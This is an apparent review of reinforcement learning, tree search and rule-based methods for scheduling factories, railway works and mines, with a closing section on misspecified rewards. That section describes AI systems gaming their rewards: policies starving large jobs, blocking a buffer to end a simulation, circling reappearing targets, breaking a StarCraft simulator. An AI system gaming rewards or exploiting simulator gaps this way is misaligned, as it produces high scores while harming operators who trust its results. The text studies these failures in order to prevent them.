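With a limit of 400 time units, choosing an order that has waited 100 earns a reward of 8.2, one that has waited 360 earns 4.8, and one that has waited 800 or more earns 2. The idea is that a policy can keep finding orders with time to spare only if it prevents queues of urgent ones from building up.

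A second version gradually switched to a global reward based on the number of violations among recently finished orders. The table shows the average number of violations per finished order.

| Method | Product 0 | Product 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Most urgent first | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Policy with the local reward | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Policy that switched to the global reward | 2.4 | 1.7 |

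The "most urgent first" rule picks the order with the lowest ratio if that ratio is 0.5 or below, and otherwise goes by due date. It did no better than first in, first out on one product and worse on the other, although only it took the limits into account. Saving the most urgent order may use time that several others needed.

Altenmüller and colleagues note that the policy with the local reward chose many orders with time to spare and possibly let some others run far over their limits. A missed limit counts as one violation however long the order waits. The table covers only finished orders, so an order that never left a buffer would not appear in it. The policy with the global reward chose more evenly between old and new orders.

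Slowing down the shop also makes the limits easier to meet. Early experiments showed a tendency to start fewer new orders, so the team added a reward for keeping a planned amount of work in the buffers. They also let the policy with the global reward speed up or slow down the release of orders, which neither rule could do, so some of its advantage may come from this extra control. The study gives no throughput figures to show whether the shop finished as many orders.

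### A rule and a penalty for the same limit

*Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026) applies both a hard rule and a penalty to the same constraint. The researchers, from Politecnico di Milano and the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, trained policies in a detailed simulation of an entire chip factory. Whenever a machine becomes free, one central policy chooses the next batch of wafers, sometimes from thousands of candidates.

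Some wafers can corrode if the factory breaks certain process limits. If $\pi$ is the policy's own set of probabilities, the factory acts on

$$\mu(a \mid s) = C\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, s\big),$$

where $C$ is a rule that allows only valid actions. In addition, the reward for each decision subtracts processing time, idle time and the time by which a corrosion limit is exceeded. The rule keeps the actions valid, while the penalty is meant to teach the policy to respect the limits itself. This makes sense if a good earlier decision can prevent wafers from getting close to a limit in the first place, which a rule for the current decision can't do.

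The team first trained the policies on data recorded under random decisions, using only the rewards for single decisions, including the corrosion penalty. It then trained most of them further in the simulator, where the reward was the change in factory-wide output and machine use over six-hour periods. This second stage dropped the corrosion penalty but kept the rule.

The tests covered ten scenarios not used in training, each with three random starts. Compared with first in, first out, the best policy raised throughput by 18.0% after the first stage and 20.7% after the second. Shortest processing time first, a far simpler method, raised it by 13.9%.

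A separate test trained PPO policies from scratch, with and without the rewards for single decisions. Throughput was 14.0% higher than under first-in, first-out scheduling when these rewards were included, and 15.9% higher when they were not. The margins of error, about 4 percentage points each, overlap widely, so dropping the rewards did no clear harm. The test removed the terms for processing time, idle time and corrosion together, and it measured output and machine use, not how often the rule overrode the policy. It therefore can't show whether the policy learned anything useful from the corrosion penalty.

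### A soft shield against late orders

A shield is a program that checks a policy's choice before the factory carries it out. Li and Lin (2023), who work for the battery maker CATL, built one for due dates in *Scheduling Distributed Flexible Assembly Lines using Safe Reinforcement Learning with Soft Shielding*. They studied assembly lines where switching products can take days. A choice that saves changeover time now can make a job late many decisions later.

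Their policy chooses among the jobs suggested by ten dispatching rules. In training, it earns more for short changeovers and pays a penalty of 0.28 for a decision that makes a job late. After training, the shield runs 1,200 simulations before each real decision:

1. The program draws a first action from the policy's probabilities.
2. It continues to draw actions from the policy until it has scheduled all jobs or one of them is late.
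3. It records a result of 1 if every job was on time, or −1 if one was late.

If the simulations chose action $a$ a total of $n$ times, with results $u_1, \dots, u_n$, its score is

$$G(a) = \frac{\alpha}{n+1}\sum_{k=1}^{n} u_k + (1-\alpha)\,v(s') + \frac{\beta\,\pi(a \mid s)}{n+1}.$$

Here $v(s')$ is the value network's estimate for the next state and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy's probability for the action. Li and Lin set $\alpha$ to 0.95 and $\beta$ to 0.33, so the simulated results largely determine the score. The program carries out the action with the highest score. The method stores results only for the first decision and builds no deeper tree, although Li and Lin describe it as based on Monte Carlo tree search.

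In the three-job example, C would be late in every simulation that starts with A or B, and on time in every one that starts with C. The shield would therefore choose C, whatever penalty weight was used in training. If the firm later changed C's due date, the simulations would use the new date immediately, but the value network and the policy would not immediately reflect the change.

Li and Lin tested the shield on five instances with 61 to 170 jobs. The table gives changeover time and tardiness per line and day, in each case from the best of five runs.

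| Jobs | Changeover, no shield | Changeover, shield | Tardiness, no shield | Tardiness, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 0.868 | 0.939 | 0.124 | 0.100 |
| 88 | 1.107 | 1.357 | 0.982 | 0.265 |
| 121 | 0.756 | 0.905 | 0.539 | 0.405 |
| 151 | 0.556 | 0.792 | 1.232 | 0.511 |
| 170 | 0.941 | 0.967 | 0.753 | 0.551 |

The shield reduced tardiness on every instance, by 19% to 73%, and increased changeover time by 3% to 42%. On average, a genetic algorithm produced slightly less tardiness and slightly more changeover time than the shield. The CPLEX solver did worse than both on the three smaller instances and found no valid schedule for the two larger ones within an hour.

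The shield is soft because it never forbids an action, even if every option leads to a late job. In that case, its score doesn't distinguish between one job that is an hour late and ten jobs that are days late. If all the simulations end with a late job, the first term becomes $-\alpha n/(n+1)$, which is −0.48 for an action tried once and −0.95 for one tried a thousand times. Unless the value network outweighs this difference, the shield favors the actions that the policy rated least promising. Recording the total tardiness of each simulated schedule, instead of stopping at the first late job, would let the shield choose the least harmful option.

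## Scheduling railway, maintenance and mining works

In works scheduling (maintenance, construction and extraction), access to the site is usually the main constraint. Track repairs have to wait for a gap between trains, and miners have to remove the overlying rock before they can reach the ore. Crews and vehicles also travel between sites, whereas in a job shop the jobs travel to the machines.

### Hong Kong's nightly works

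Hong Kong's rail operator, MTR, maintains its lines in the roughly four to five hours each night when no passenger trains run. *Engineering Works Scheduling for Hong Kong's Rail Network* (Chun and Suen, 2014) describes the engine that plans this work. Each week it handles more than 2,600 jobs involving over 10,000 maintenance staff. More than 200 of the jobs need a possession, the exclusive use of a section of track.

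The jobs get in each other's way in several respects:

- Some need the power off to protect the workers, while others need it on so that engineering trains can run. On the commuter lines, the power zones don't match the track sections.
- An engineering train needs a clear path to its site, past any other jobs on the way.
- Jobs share a limited supply of locomotives, wagons and train operators.
- On open-air sections, the planners have to limit the total noise in an area.
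- Passenger trains need somewhere to park overnight, away from the crews.

Suppose a line is free for four and a half hours one night. Jobs A and B are next to each other, take two hours each and need the power off. Job C takes three hours on the same section and needs the power on. A and B can be done at the same time under one closure, but C can't overlap with them. All three jobs would take five hours, so C has to wait for another night. Finishing A and B 20 minutes sooner wouldn't make room for C, but finishing them 30 minutes sooner would. Makespan is therefore a poor objective here, because it counts every minute saved equally. The objective of MTR's engine is instead to fit in as many jobs as possible.

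The engine treats the task as a constraint problem, with variables for whether to grant each request and whether to combine it with another. It uses neither reinforcement learning nor MCTS. It takes the requests in order of priority and time, grants those that break no hard rule, and combines nearby jobs so that they can share equipment. A second pass uses the freed resources to fit in more jobs. If something changes after planners approve the schedule, a repair algorithm tries to fit the change in. *Scheduling Engineering Works for the MTR Corporation in Hong Kong* (Chun, Yeung and colleagues, 2005) describes the first version, which also used a genetic algorithm.

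This is close to a dispatching rule with a strict action mask. Chun and Suen report that it saves several person-days of planning a week, but they don't compare its schedules with a solver's, so it is unclear how many more jobs a solver could fit in.

### The cost of closing a track

Renewing a stretch of rail can take up to 11 hours, which is too long for one night, so the planner has to decide which traffic to disrupt. *Optimization of annual planned rail maintenance* (Oudshoorn, Koppenberg and Yorke-Smith, 2021) schedules a year of major maintenance for the entire Dutch network, with more than 600 jobs and over 8,000 options for each.

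Every extra minute of passengers' travel time has a price, which is 30% higher for passengers who have to take a replacement bus. If a closure delays 1,000 people by 20 minutes each and half of them go by bus, it costs the same as 23,000 minutes of delay without a bus. A separate factor adjusts the cost according to the month, and each affected freight train adds a fine. Hard constraints prevent the program from closing a line and its detour at the same time, or every border crossing at once.

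Two jobs on the same section at the same time disrupt traffic only once. The disruption a job adds therefore depends on which other jobs share its closure. A reward that penalized each job separately for its disruption would give a learned scheduler no incentive to combine jobs.

Oudshoorn and colleagues used an evolutionary method, a greedy method and a hybrid of the two to schedule railway maintenance. The hybrid produced better schedules than those in use, and the results informed planning for 2021 and beyond at ProRail, the Dutch infrastructure manager. They also cite two 2013 studies that used reinforcement learning for the related problems of road and power-grid maintenance.

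### Servicing trains at a Dutch depot

At a train depot in The Hague, each train arrives at a fixed time, needs cleaning or technical checks on particular tracks, and has to leave on schedule. Trains also block one another, so the planner has to schedule the shunting. The operator, NS, used a local search to make these plans, but it couldn't adjust a plan already under way when an unexpected train arrived.

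In *Solving Train Maintenance Scheduling Problem with Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Zhong (2018) tried building the plan one decision at a time, so that planning could restart from any situation. Each decision was to move a train, start a service, send a train out or wait. A network learned to make these decisions by copying plans from the local search, without reinforcement learning.

A policy that is right 90% of the time has only about a 4% chance of making 30 correct decisions in a row, so Zhong added a search to recover from mistakes. With four trains and the same network, MCTS solved 89.5% of the test runs in 20 seconds, compared with 66% for a randomized greedy search and 35% for a best-first search. MCTS did not keep this advantage on larger problems. The following results are from the final tests, which used separately trained networks for each size.

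| Trains | Runs solved within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| 4 | 91% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 10, 12 or 14 | 0% |

NS's local search had produced plans for these instances, including those with 14 trains, in 20 seconds each.

The reward may be part of the problem. A complete plan that works scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and the search stops at its first success. Until then, every average in the tree is 0, so only the network's prior and the visit counts guide the search. The prior was also weak. The network predicted both the train and the destination track correctly for only 22% of moves with four trains and 11% with 14. The local search chooses some moves at random, which made its plans hard for the network to copy.

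### Timetables for moving trains

Train timetabling is a related problem because works and trains compete for the same track. Jusup, Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time train (re-)scheduling without human-expert knowledge*, trained a version of AlphaZero that chooses an action for every train at each step. Its network also estimates whether the schedule will be feasible. The model learned to send trains along the shortest path where possible and to keep them apart where they would otherwise collide. The abstract gives no problem size or comparison with another method.

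He, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Train Timetable Generation Technology Based on Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm*, compared methods for removing timetable conflicts on a 314 km section of the Beijing–Shanghai high-speed line, such as trains running too close together or needing the same station track. With 20 trains in one direction over three hours, neural MCTS reached the maximum score of 3,800 after 2.6 hours of training. PPO took 18.1 hours, and a deep version of Q-learning was still 10 points short after 37.6 hours.

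The tree search's lead over PPO depends on its settings. With the best settings, it needed 5.5 million training steps to reach the maximum, while PPO needed 35.5 million. With the next four sets, it needed 13, 17 and 44 million steps in three cases and did not reach the maximum within 45 million in the fourth.

A larger test had 120 pairs of trains over 18 hours and 45,600 initial conflicts, all of which the program removed in 90 hours. But the trains started in six groups of 20 pairs, three hours apart, and 45,600 is exactly twelve times the 3,800 conflicts in the small test. The larger test therefore looks much like twelve copies of the small one, six in each direction, and is weaker evidence about scaling than the number of trains suggests.

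He and colleagues also report 16.4% less delay and 9.7% less energy use. Neither quantity is in the stated objective, and a starting timetable full of conflicts is easy to improve on. They don't compare the method with a solver. Their model leaves out construction and maintenance windows, so it can't yet plan traffic around works. They acknowledge that a significant gap remains before the method can be used in practice.

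### German trains without tree search

*Intelligent Railway Capacity and Traffic Management Using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Schneider, Roets and colleagues, describes a 2024 prototype from the German railway that both plans and dispatches trains. All trains share one neural network, trained with a form of deep Q-learning, which sets their speeds and the switches in front of them. The network receives a tree describing the tracks ahead of each train as input, but the prototype does not use tree search.

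A train earns 1 point for each stop it reaches and 1 for its destination. Discounting makes points earned sooner worth more, but the reward doesn't account for a timetable, so a late train can still earn nearly full points.

The team tested the policy in a detailed simulation of the network around Magdeburg, with 29 stations and 17 to 41 trains. The policy completed 94% of the requested journeys, while a simple baseline completed about 15%. The baseline runs every train at full speed, picks randomly among suitable routes and ignores the other trains, so most trains end up in gridlock. A solver or an experienced dispatcher would have been a much harder test.

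The policy still completed 94% of journeys when the team blocked a busy track in the middle of the network. It had trained with other tracks blocked, but not this one. It rerouted the affected trains and moved others out of their way. Planning an average of 42 minutes of traffic took less than 30 seconds. A planner could use such a policy to estimate how a proposed closure would affect trains, though the study didn't test this.

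### Adapting a copper mine's schedule

A mine planner divides the deposit into blocks and decides when to extract each one and where to send it. A shovel can't take a block until all the blocks above it within a safe slope are gone, along with at least one neighboring block to give access. An operation in a job shop, by comparison, waits for only one earlier operation of its job. The planner also has only estimates of each block's metal content, which change as new drilling data arrive.

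Kumar (2020) applied neural MCTS to this problem in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Real-time Production Planning with Incoming New Information*, working with Roussos Dimitrakopoulos at McGill University. The case study covers two copper mines with 4,800 blocks to schedule over 13 weeks. At each decision, the program chooses a block and a destination for every shovel.

An action mask enforces the rules on slopes, access and permitted destinations. The reward is the income from metal minus costs and penalties, averaged over 100 scenarios for the ore and the equipment. Penalties apply when the schedule misses production limits or sends too much arsenic to a mill, so these limits are soft.

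During training, the program ran 500 simulations before each decision. It scored actions by combining rollout results with the value network's estimate, giving the rollouts three times as much weight. Training took about two days, after which the network could adapt the full schedule to new data in about two minutes without tree search.

The table compares the old schedule with the adapted one after an update of the ore and equipment data. The figures are changes from the original forecast.

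| Quantity | Old schedule | Adapted schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | +5% | +12% |
| Copper concentrate | +2% | +14% |
| Gold | +11% | +22% |
| Copper plates | +5% | −2% |

The new data alone raised the expected cash flow by 5%, so adapting the schedule added 7 percentage points. The adapted schedule also kept arsenic mostly within the limit by mixing ore from the two mines, while the old schedule would have exceeded the limit by a wide margin. Copper plate production fell because the network sent more ore to the mills and less to the leach pads, where chemicals dissolve the copper out of the rock.

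These are forecasts for simulated scenarios, not measured profits. The comparison also favors the network, because the old schedule kept its original extraction order and destinations. Kumar didn't rerun an existing optimizer on the new data or train a network without tree search, so the source of the gain is uncertain.

The method may also perform worse with more shovels. If each of four shovels has five combinations of block and destination, there are 625 possible joint actions. The program considers only the first 256 permitted actions, so it can miss better ones.

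Learning can also help improve a complete mine schedule. In *Learning to Schedule Heuristics for the Simultaneous Stochastic Optimization of Mining Complexes* (2022), simulated annealing repeatedly changes the schedule, and reinforcement learning guides the choice of changes. The policy chooses a type of change rather than a move for every shovel, which avoids the growing number of joint actions. According to the paper, exact methods become impractical for such problems beyond a few thousand blocks.

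### What operators use every day

None of these railway and mining studies reports daily use of a method that combines a trained network with tree search. They tested their methods in simulations or on stored instances, even when the data came from a working depot or mine. The closest example is the tree search used at the electroplating plant since 2018, but its network only predicts waiting times, and it schedules factory work rather than railway or mining work.

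The Hong Kong engine, by contrast, has scheduled all engineering works on the city's rail lines every day since July 2013, according to City University of Hong Kong's *AI Success Stories*. The university developed the engine, so its account isn't independent. Planners still review the weekly schedule before approving it.

MTR took months to get the engine's rules right. It introduced the surrounding software without the engine in November 2012 and used the data collected to test the rules. Chun and Suen report that these tests uncovered gaps. The engine ran alongside the existing process from May 2013 and replaced it in July. A learned scheduler would need the same rules in its simulator or action mask, and if they had gaps, it could learn to plan works that the railway can't safely carry out.

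## How misspecified rewards fail in operation

A reward is misspecified if a worse schedule can score higher than a better one. More training doesn't fix this, because a better-trained program gets closer to the schedule that the reward wrongly ranks first. Schedules can also be poor because training failed, the simulator is inaccurate or the workload has changed. These problems can look the same on the shop floor, but they need different fixes.

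### Telling the causes apart

In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) shows how the same bad behavior can have opposite causes. A program uses Q-learning to cross a 5 × 5 grid. It gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for falling into a pit, and loses 0.1 for every other step. When Jueng replaced the pit penalty with a reward of 5 points, the program learned to head for a pit in all ten training runs.

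Inadequate exploration caused this behavior, although Jueng first attributed it to a bad reward. The changed reward was adequate, since the best policy under it still goes to the goal, which is worth 6.38 points from the start after discounting, compared with about 4.0 for a pit. But the pits are closer and end the episode, so the program rarely got far enough to learn what the goal was worth.

With a pit value of +20, the program again headed for a pit in all ten runs. This time the problem is the reward, because the best policy also heads for a pit whenever the pit value is above 7.774. Better exploration would solve the problem below that value, but above it would only make the program reach a pit more reliably.

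Jueng could calculate the best policy because the grid is tiny. On a large job shop, a designer can instead use the written reward to score a schedule that the planners prefer. If it earns more than the policy's schedule, training missed a better schedule; if it earns less, the reward ranks the two wrongly. The reward for the Opel production cell seems to have ranked schedules wrongly, since the hybrid mask earned a higher reward than the mask based on the plant's rules but produced a lower output than those rules did.

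This test relies on an accurate simulator. Suppose switching machine 1 from job A to job B in the three-job example takes 3 time units, and the simulator leaves this out. The simulator then gives ABC a makespan of 9, but on the real machines ABC takes 12, longer than the 11 for ACB. The reward, minus the makespan, is still right, and only the simulator needs fixing.

A policy can also fail because the work has changed since training. *RLScheduler* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) trained policies to order jobs on supercomputers with a low average slowdown (total time divided by running time). On one set of recorded jobs, a policy trained on the same record had an average slowdown of 398. A policy trained with the same reward on artificial jobs had a slowdown of 1,364, worse than the 548 achieved by the best of five fixed rules. Retraining or training on a wider mix of jobs would help here.

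### An episode that ends too early

Factory work is continuous, so designers usually train on a fixed period. How the reward treats jobs left unfinished at the end of that period can determine which schedule scores highest. Suppose an episode of the three-job example stops at time 8. Each job finished by then earns 1 point, and each time unit that C is late subtracts $w$ points. The table compares applying the lateness penalty only when C finishes with applying it as the lateness builds up.

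| Order | Finished by time 8 | Charged at the finish | Charged as it builds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A, B | $2$ | $2 - 3w$ |
| ACB | A, C | $2 - w$ | $2 - w$ |
| BAC | B | $1$ | $1 - 3w$ |
| BCA | B, C | $2 - 3w$ | $2 - 3w$ |
| CAB | C | $1$ | $1$ |
| CBA | C | $1$ | $1$ |

If the lateness penalty is applied only when a job finishes, the sequence ABC earns the highest reward at any positive weight $w$. It leaves C unfinished, so C's lateness is never penalized. A designer who notices that C is late may raise $w$, but this lowers the reward only for sequences that finish C late and leaves ABC's reward unchanged.

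If the charge builds up while C waits, the weight again affects which order is best. ACB is best when $w < 1$, and starting with C is best when $w > 1$. CAB and CBA still tie, although their makespans are 12 and 14, because neither finishes a second job by time 8. A longer episode would break the tie.

Chip factories need this correction because production takes weeks and many wafers are unfinished when a simulation stops. *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an objective with separate parts for finished and unfinished batches. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025), a study by researchers working with the chipmaker Infineon, gives every production step its own due date, equal to the final due date minus the planned time for the remaining steps. In the three-job example, C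 needs 1 time unit on machine 2, so it should leave machine 1 by time 4, and a delay shows up before C misses its final due date.

The Infineon team also tried to stop the policy from improving one figure at the expense of others. Its cost function started with the tardiness of finished wafers relative to their tardiness under a dispatching rule. The cost rose at least tenfold if unfinished wafers were later than under the rule or if fewer wafers were finished. This worked on two public factory models but not on data from a real factory, where it was much harder to match the rule's throughput. The penalty is so steep that a policy one wafer short of the rule's throughput scores almost as badly as one that is 5% short. For the real factory, the team switched to a smoother formula that multiplies the combined tardiness of finished and unfinished wafers by the square of the throughput shortfall.

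### Five recurring failures

The table lists five common failures and the evidence for each. All the documented scheduling cases come from simulations, some based on real job records, so they show what a policy learned to do but not what it cost a firm.

| Failure | Symptom | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some jobs never run | The average wait falls while the longest wait grows | Documented in scheduling |
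| Busy machines, too much unfinished work | Utilization rises but output doesn't | Derived for utilization rewards; documented in scheduling for a reward for bringing in orders |
| Local gains that hold up a bottleneck | Single machines or jobs do well, but the whole schedule gets longer | Documented in scheduling |
| Inaction | Machines stand idle while jobs wait | Documented in scheduling |
| Exploited gaps in the simulator | High rewards from plans that make no sense in the plant | Documented in scheduling and in games |

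### Jobs that never run

In *Deep Back-Filling*, Wang, Harwood and Rodriguez (2024) point out that a steady supply of small jobs can keep a computing cluster full while a large job waits forever. A scheduler rewarded for utilization would then receive the maximum reward.

A reward for low slowdown has a similar bias. An hour's wait gives a 10-second job a slowdown of 361 but a 10-hour job a slowdown of only 1.1, so a policy gains far more reward by reducing the short job's wait.

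Wang and colleagues trained a scheduler for a simulated cluster with 256 processors. The scheduler was given only a fixed number of the waiting jobs as input, and the team varied how many came from the front of the queue and how many from the back. Among the versions given ten jobs, the one given only the newest had the shortest average wait. But it also ran fewer of the jobs that needed more than 128 processors, and the team warns against using it in a real system. An episode ended once 1,000 jobs had started, whatever was left in the queue, so the scheduler could do well without starting the largest ones.

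Missing information explains part of this failure, since a policy can't choose a job that isn't in its observations. The reward also has a weakness. Its penalty for total waiting time in the queue, which the team expected to prevent starvation, is divided by the highest total so far, so it can never exceed 1. When the total reaches a new record, letting it grow further doesn't increase the penalty, and it reduces the penalty for the same amount of waiting later.

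One remedy is to base the reward on whoever is worst off. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues calculated the average slowdown for each user and rewarded the policy for lowering the highest of these averages. The policy's highest average was 2,712 on one set of recorded jobs and 519 on another, compared with 3,840 and 583 for the best fixed rules. This reward protects users but not individual jobs. One user in the second set had submitted about 40,000 jobs, so a single job that never ran would hardly affect that user's average. A firm that cares about every job can set a maximum wait, after which a job goes to the front of the queue.

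### Busy machines and unfinished work

Suppose each part on a production line needs 1 hour on machine 1 and then 2 hours on machine 2. If machine 1 runs for a whole 8-hour shift, it processes eight parts, but machine 2 finishes only three of them. If machine 1 instead starts a part only when machine 2 will soon need one, it processes four, and machine 2 still finishes three. The first plan has an average utilization of 94% and leaves five parts unfinished at the end of the shift. The second has an average utilization of 69% and leaves one. A reward for utilization favors the first plan, although the extra machine time produces only four more unfinished parts.

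Such rewards are common. The job shop scheduler in *Ontology-Enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents in Dynamic and Partially Observable Environments* (2024) maximizes average machine utilization. Yeganeh and colleagues rewarded their chip factory policies for utilization and completed wafer moves in the second stage of training. A move counts even if the wafer is still far from finished, so a policy could raise its reward by pushing wafers through early steps into a queue. The study doesn't report that this happened, and finished output rose in its tests.

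Kuhnle's transport experiment comes closer to showing the failure. Policies rewarded only for bringing orders to machines filled the system with orders. Utilization was only 2.2 percentage points higher than with equal rewards for bringing orders in and taking them away, while the average wait was 43% longer.

Rewards based on averages can have the same problem. One reward the Infineon team tested amounts to the number of wafers finished in a day divided by the average tardiness of all wafers, finished or not. Suppose 100 wafers finish each day, another 900 are in production, and the average tardiness is 10 hours. Adding 500 wafers that are not yet late lowers the average to 6.7 hours, so the reward rises by half even if output stays the same. The reward that worked best in the team's tests divides by both the total tardiness and the number of wafers, so adding the 500 wafers lowers that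 reward by a third.

A designer can avoid the incentive by rewarding only finished products and penalizing work in progress, or by setting a hard limit on the number of jobs in the shop at once.

### Local gains and shortsighted policies

A good choice for one machine or job can delay the rest of the shop. In Pol's conveyor plant, for example, the agents each took the fastest machine for themselves. The remedy was a reward based on the makespan of all the products.

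Shortsighted training can produce similar schedules even if the total reward is right. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* discusses a reward equal to an operation's processing time minus the idle time just before it, and notes that this makes long operations immediately attractive. In the three-job example, the first operation earns 4 points for job C, 3 for B and 1 for A. A policy that looks only at the next reward therefore chooses the order CBA, which gives the longest of the six schedules.

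Over the whole schedule, though, ABC earns 15 points and CBA earns 10. The reward ranks them correctly, and a policy that accounted for later points would choose ABC. Strong discounting can turn this training problem into misspecification, because it gives early points more weight in the total.

### Inaction

If the penalty for finishing a job late exceeds the reward for finishing it, a policy receives more reward by leaving the job unfinished. For example, if each finished job adds 1 point and each time unit of lateness at the finish subtracts 0.5 points, finishing a job more than two time units late lowers the total reward. Penalizing lateness while the job waits removes this incentive, because leaving the job unfinished no longer avoids the penalty.

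Wang and colleagues tested SchedInspector, an earlier program for computing clusters that learns when to reject a scheduling rule's choices. It was trained only to reduce slowdown, and it cut slowdown to 62.2, compared with 73.3 under the rule alone. But it rejected most of the rule's choices and left processors idle for long periods. Utilization was the lowest of all the methods tested, and the average wait was much longer than under the rule alone. Since the program improved the measure it was trained on, the problem seems to be the reward rather than poor learning.

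On the appliance line that Müller and colleagues studied, the policy blocked the buffer because this ended the simulation and stopped further penalties. A simple fix is to make the penalty for ending early at least as large as the total penalty for the worst possible remaining shift.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes live trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane at two sites. The reward was the negative of the energy used, so the controller would have scored highest by switching the cooling off. The team prevented this with 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on measurements such as temperatures and flow rates.

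### Gaps in the simulator

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 cases of unexpected behavior by AI systems. It distinguishes flawed rewards from environments that allow too much, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. In the boat race *CoastRunners*, a program earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there instead of finishing the race, scoring about 20% more than human players. The same reward might have worked if the targets had not reappeared.

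In a simulated battle based on *StarCraft II*, programs earned points for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that recovered over time. The programs learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again. After the designers removed this loophole, the programs found a way to break the simulator.

A factory simulator could have a similar loophole. If the reward counts completed operations and the simulator allows unlimited rework, a policy can earn reward by sending the same part through the same machine repeatedly. The blocked appliance line is a documented case of such a loophole, because the simulation stopped at the point where a real firm's losses would have begun. Designers can look for these loopholes by replaying the highest-scoring schedules in a more detailed simulator or comparing them with plant records.

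### Does stronger search make a bad reward worse?

A common argument is that a bad reward does more damage when the program is better at optimizing. It depends on the premises that stronger search finds schedules with higher rewards and that, beyond some point, schedules with higher rewards are worse for the firm.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the best attainable proxy reward can't fall when a program may choose from a larger set of policies, but that a practical search need not improve at every step. On a static job shop, a program that keeps the best schedule it has found can't lose reward by searching longer. In other settings, more planning sometimes hurts. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026), which tests planning with learned models of the environment, gives three examples where a program succeeded with a reduced search budget and failed with the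 full one.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the reward. In the three-job example, suppose the firm's real cost is the makespan plus twice C's tardiness. The program uses the reward from the episode that stops at time 8, with a penalty of 0.5 points per unit of lateness when C finishes. It samples some of the six orders at random, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest reward. The table gives the average results.

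| Orders drawn | Reward | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 16.4 |
| 20 | 1.99 | 16.9 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 17.0 |

A little search helps because the reward rules out some bad schedules. With more search, the program chooses ABC more often, and the real cost rises above that of a random order. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term overoptimization for this second phase, in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward. But a flawed reward can be better than none, even with strong search. If the firm's cost were the makespan plus C's tardiness counted once, unlimited search would give a cost of 13.0, compared with 13.8 for a random order.

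Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic experiment on how misspecified rewards fail. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained policies on the proxies and measured the policies' true reward. They varied the strength of the optimization mainly through the size of the neural networks, which they changed by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

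| Task | Proxy rewards | True reward fell | Behavior changed suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The Atari game *Riverraid* | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The traffic task is the closest to scheduling. The policy controls some of the cars that merge onto a highway, and the goal includes short journeys for everyone. One proxy rewarded high average speed instead. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the far greater number of cars on the highway moving fast. The average speed rose, but so did the average journey time, because the stopped cars never got through. Similarly, a scheduler can starve a few large jobs to speed up many small ones.

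In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even where optimizing the proxy did harm. A designer who checks a reward against ordinary schedules could therefore find good agreement and still get a bad result after training. The sudden changes are also hard to anticipate in testing, because they are difficult to predict from results on smaller networks.

These results support the second premise for five of the nine rewards and count against it for the other four. They are only indirect evidence about tree search, because Pan and colleagues varied the networks, the length of training and the precision of the actions and observations, but not the amount of lookahead.

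Later work has mostly studied language models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly attributes the harm to strong optimization, which moves a policy into situations where the proxy is no longer reliable, so small errors in the reward become systematic. It recommends limiting the proxy's influence on the choice among candidates. A scheduling program could do this by searching only among schedules close to one produced by a trusted rule. This would limit the damage from a bad reward, but also how much the program could improve on the rule when the reward is good.

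Strong search can also be useful before deployment because it shows which schedules score highest under the reward. In the three-job example, checking all six orders shows that ABC scores highest at any penalty weight. A half-trained policy would deliver C on time in some runs and late in others, and the designer might blame the training. It therefore makes sense to test a reward with more search than the finished system will use. The sudden changes in the traffic task are another reason to do so, since a later upgrade to a larger network could expose a flaw that never appeared in the first version.

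This works only if someone recognizes the resulting schedule as bad and the test instances contain the conditions that trigger the flaw. If C were due at time 9 in every test, ABC would deliver it on time, and even an exhaustive search would not reveal the flaw.

### Checks before deployment

The most basic check is to report, separately from the reward, the figures the firm cares about, such as finished orders, work in progress, the longest wait, and tardiness that counts unfinished jobs. A single figure can mislead. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the rule with the lowest slowdown kept only 48% of the processors busy, while a simple shortest-job-first rule kept 56% busy.

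Comparing the policy with dispatching rules on the same figures shows whether it improves on what the plant could already do. The result depends heavily on which rule is used. In a large public model of a chip factory, the Infineon team found that total tardiness was about 40 times as high under shortest processing time as under a rule that compares the time left before the due date with the time still needed. Almost any policy would look good next to shortest processing time, so the team compared its policies with the best rule for each factory. The policies reduced tardiness by more than 10% on the public models but by at most 4% on the real factory's data.

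Stress tests cover conditions that normal data rarely contain. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer forgot to penalize driving into lava. If no test area contains lava, the robot behaves exactly as it would with the correct reward. For a scheduler, equivalent tests might include a breakdown at the bottleneck, a rush order, an unusually large job and a nearly full buffer.

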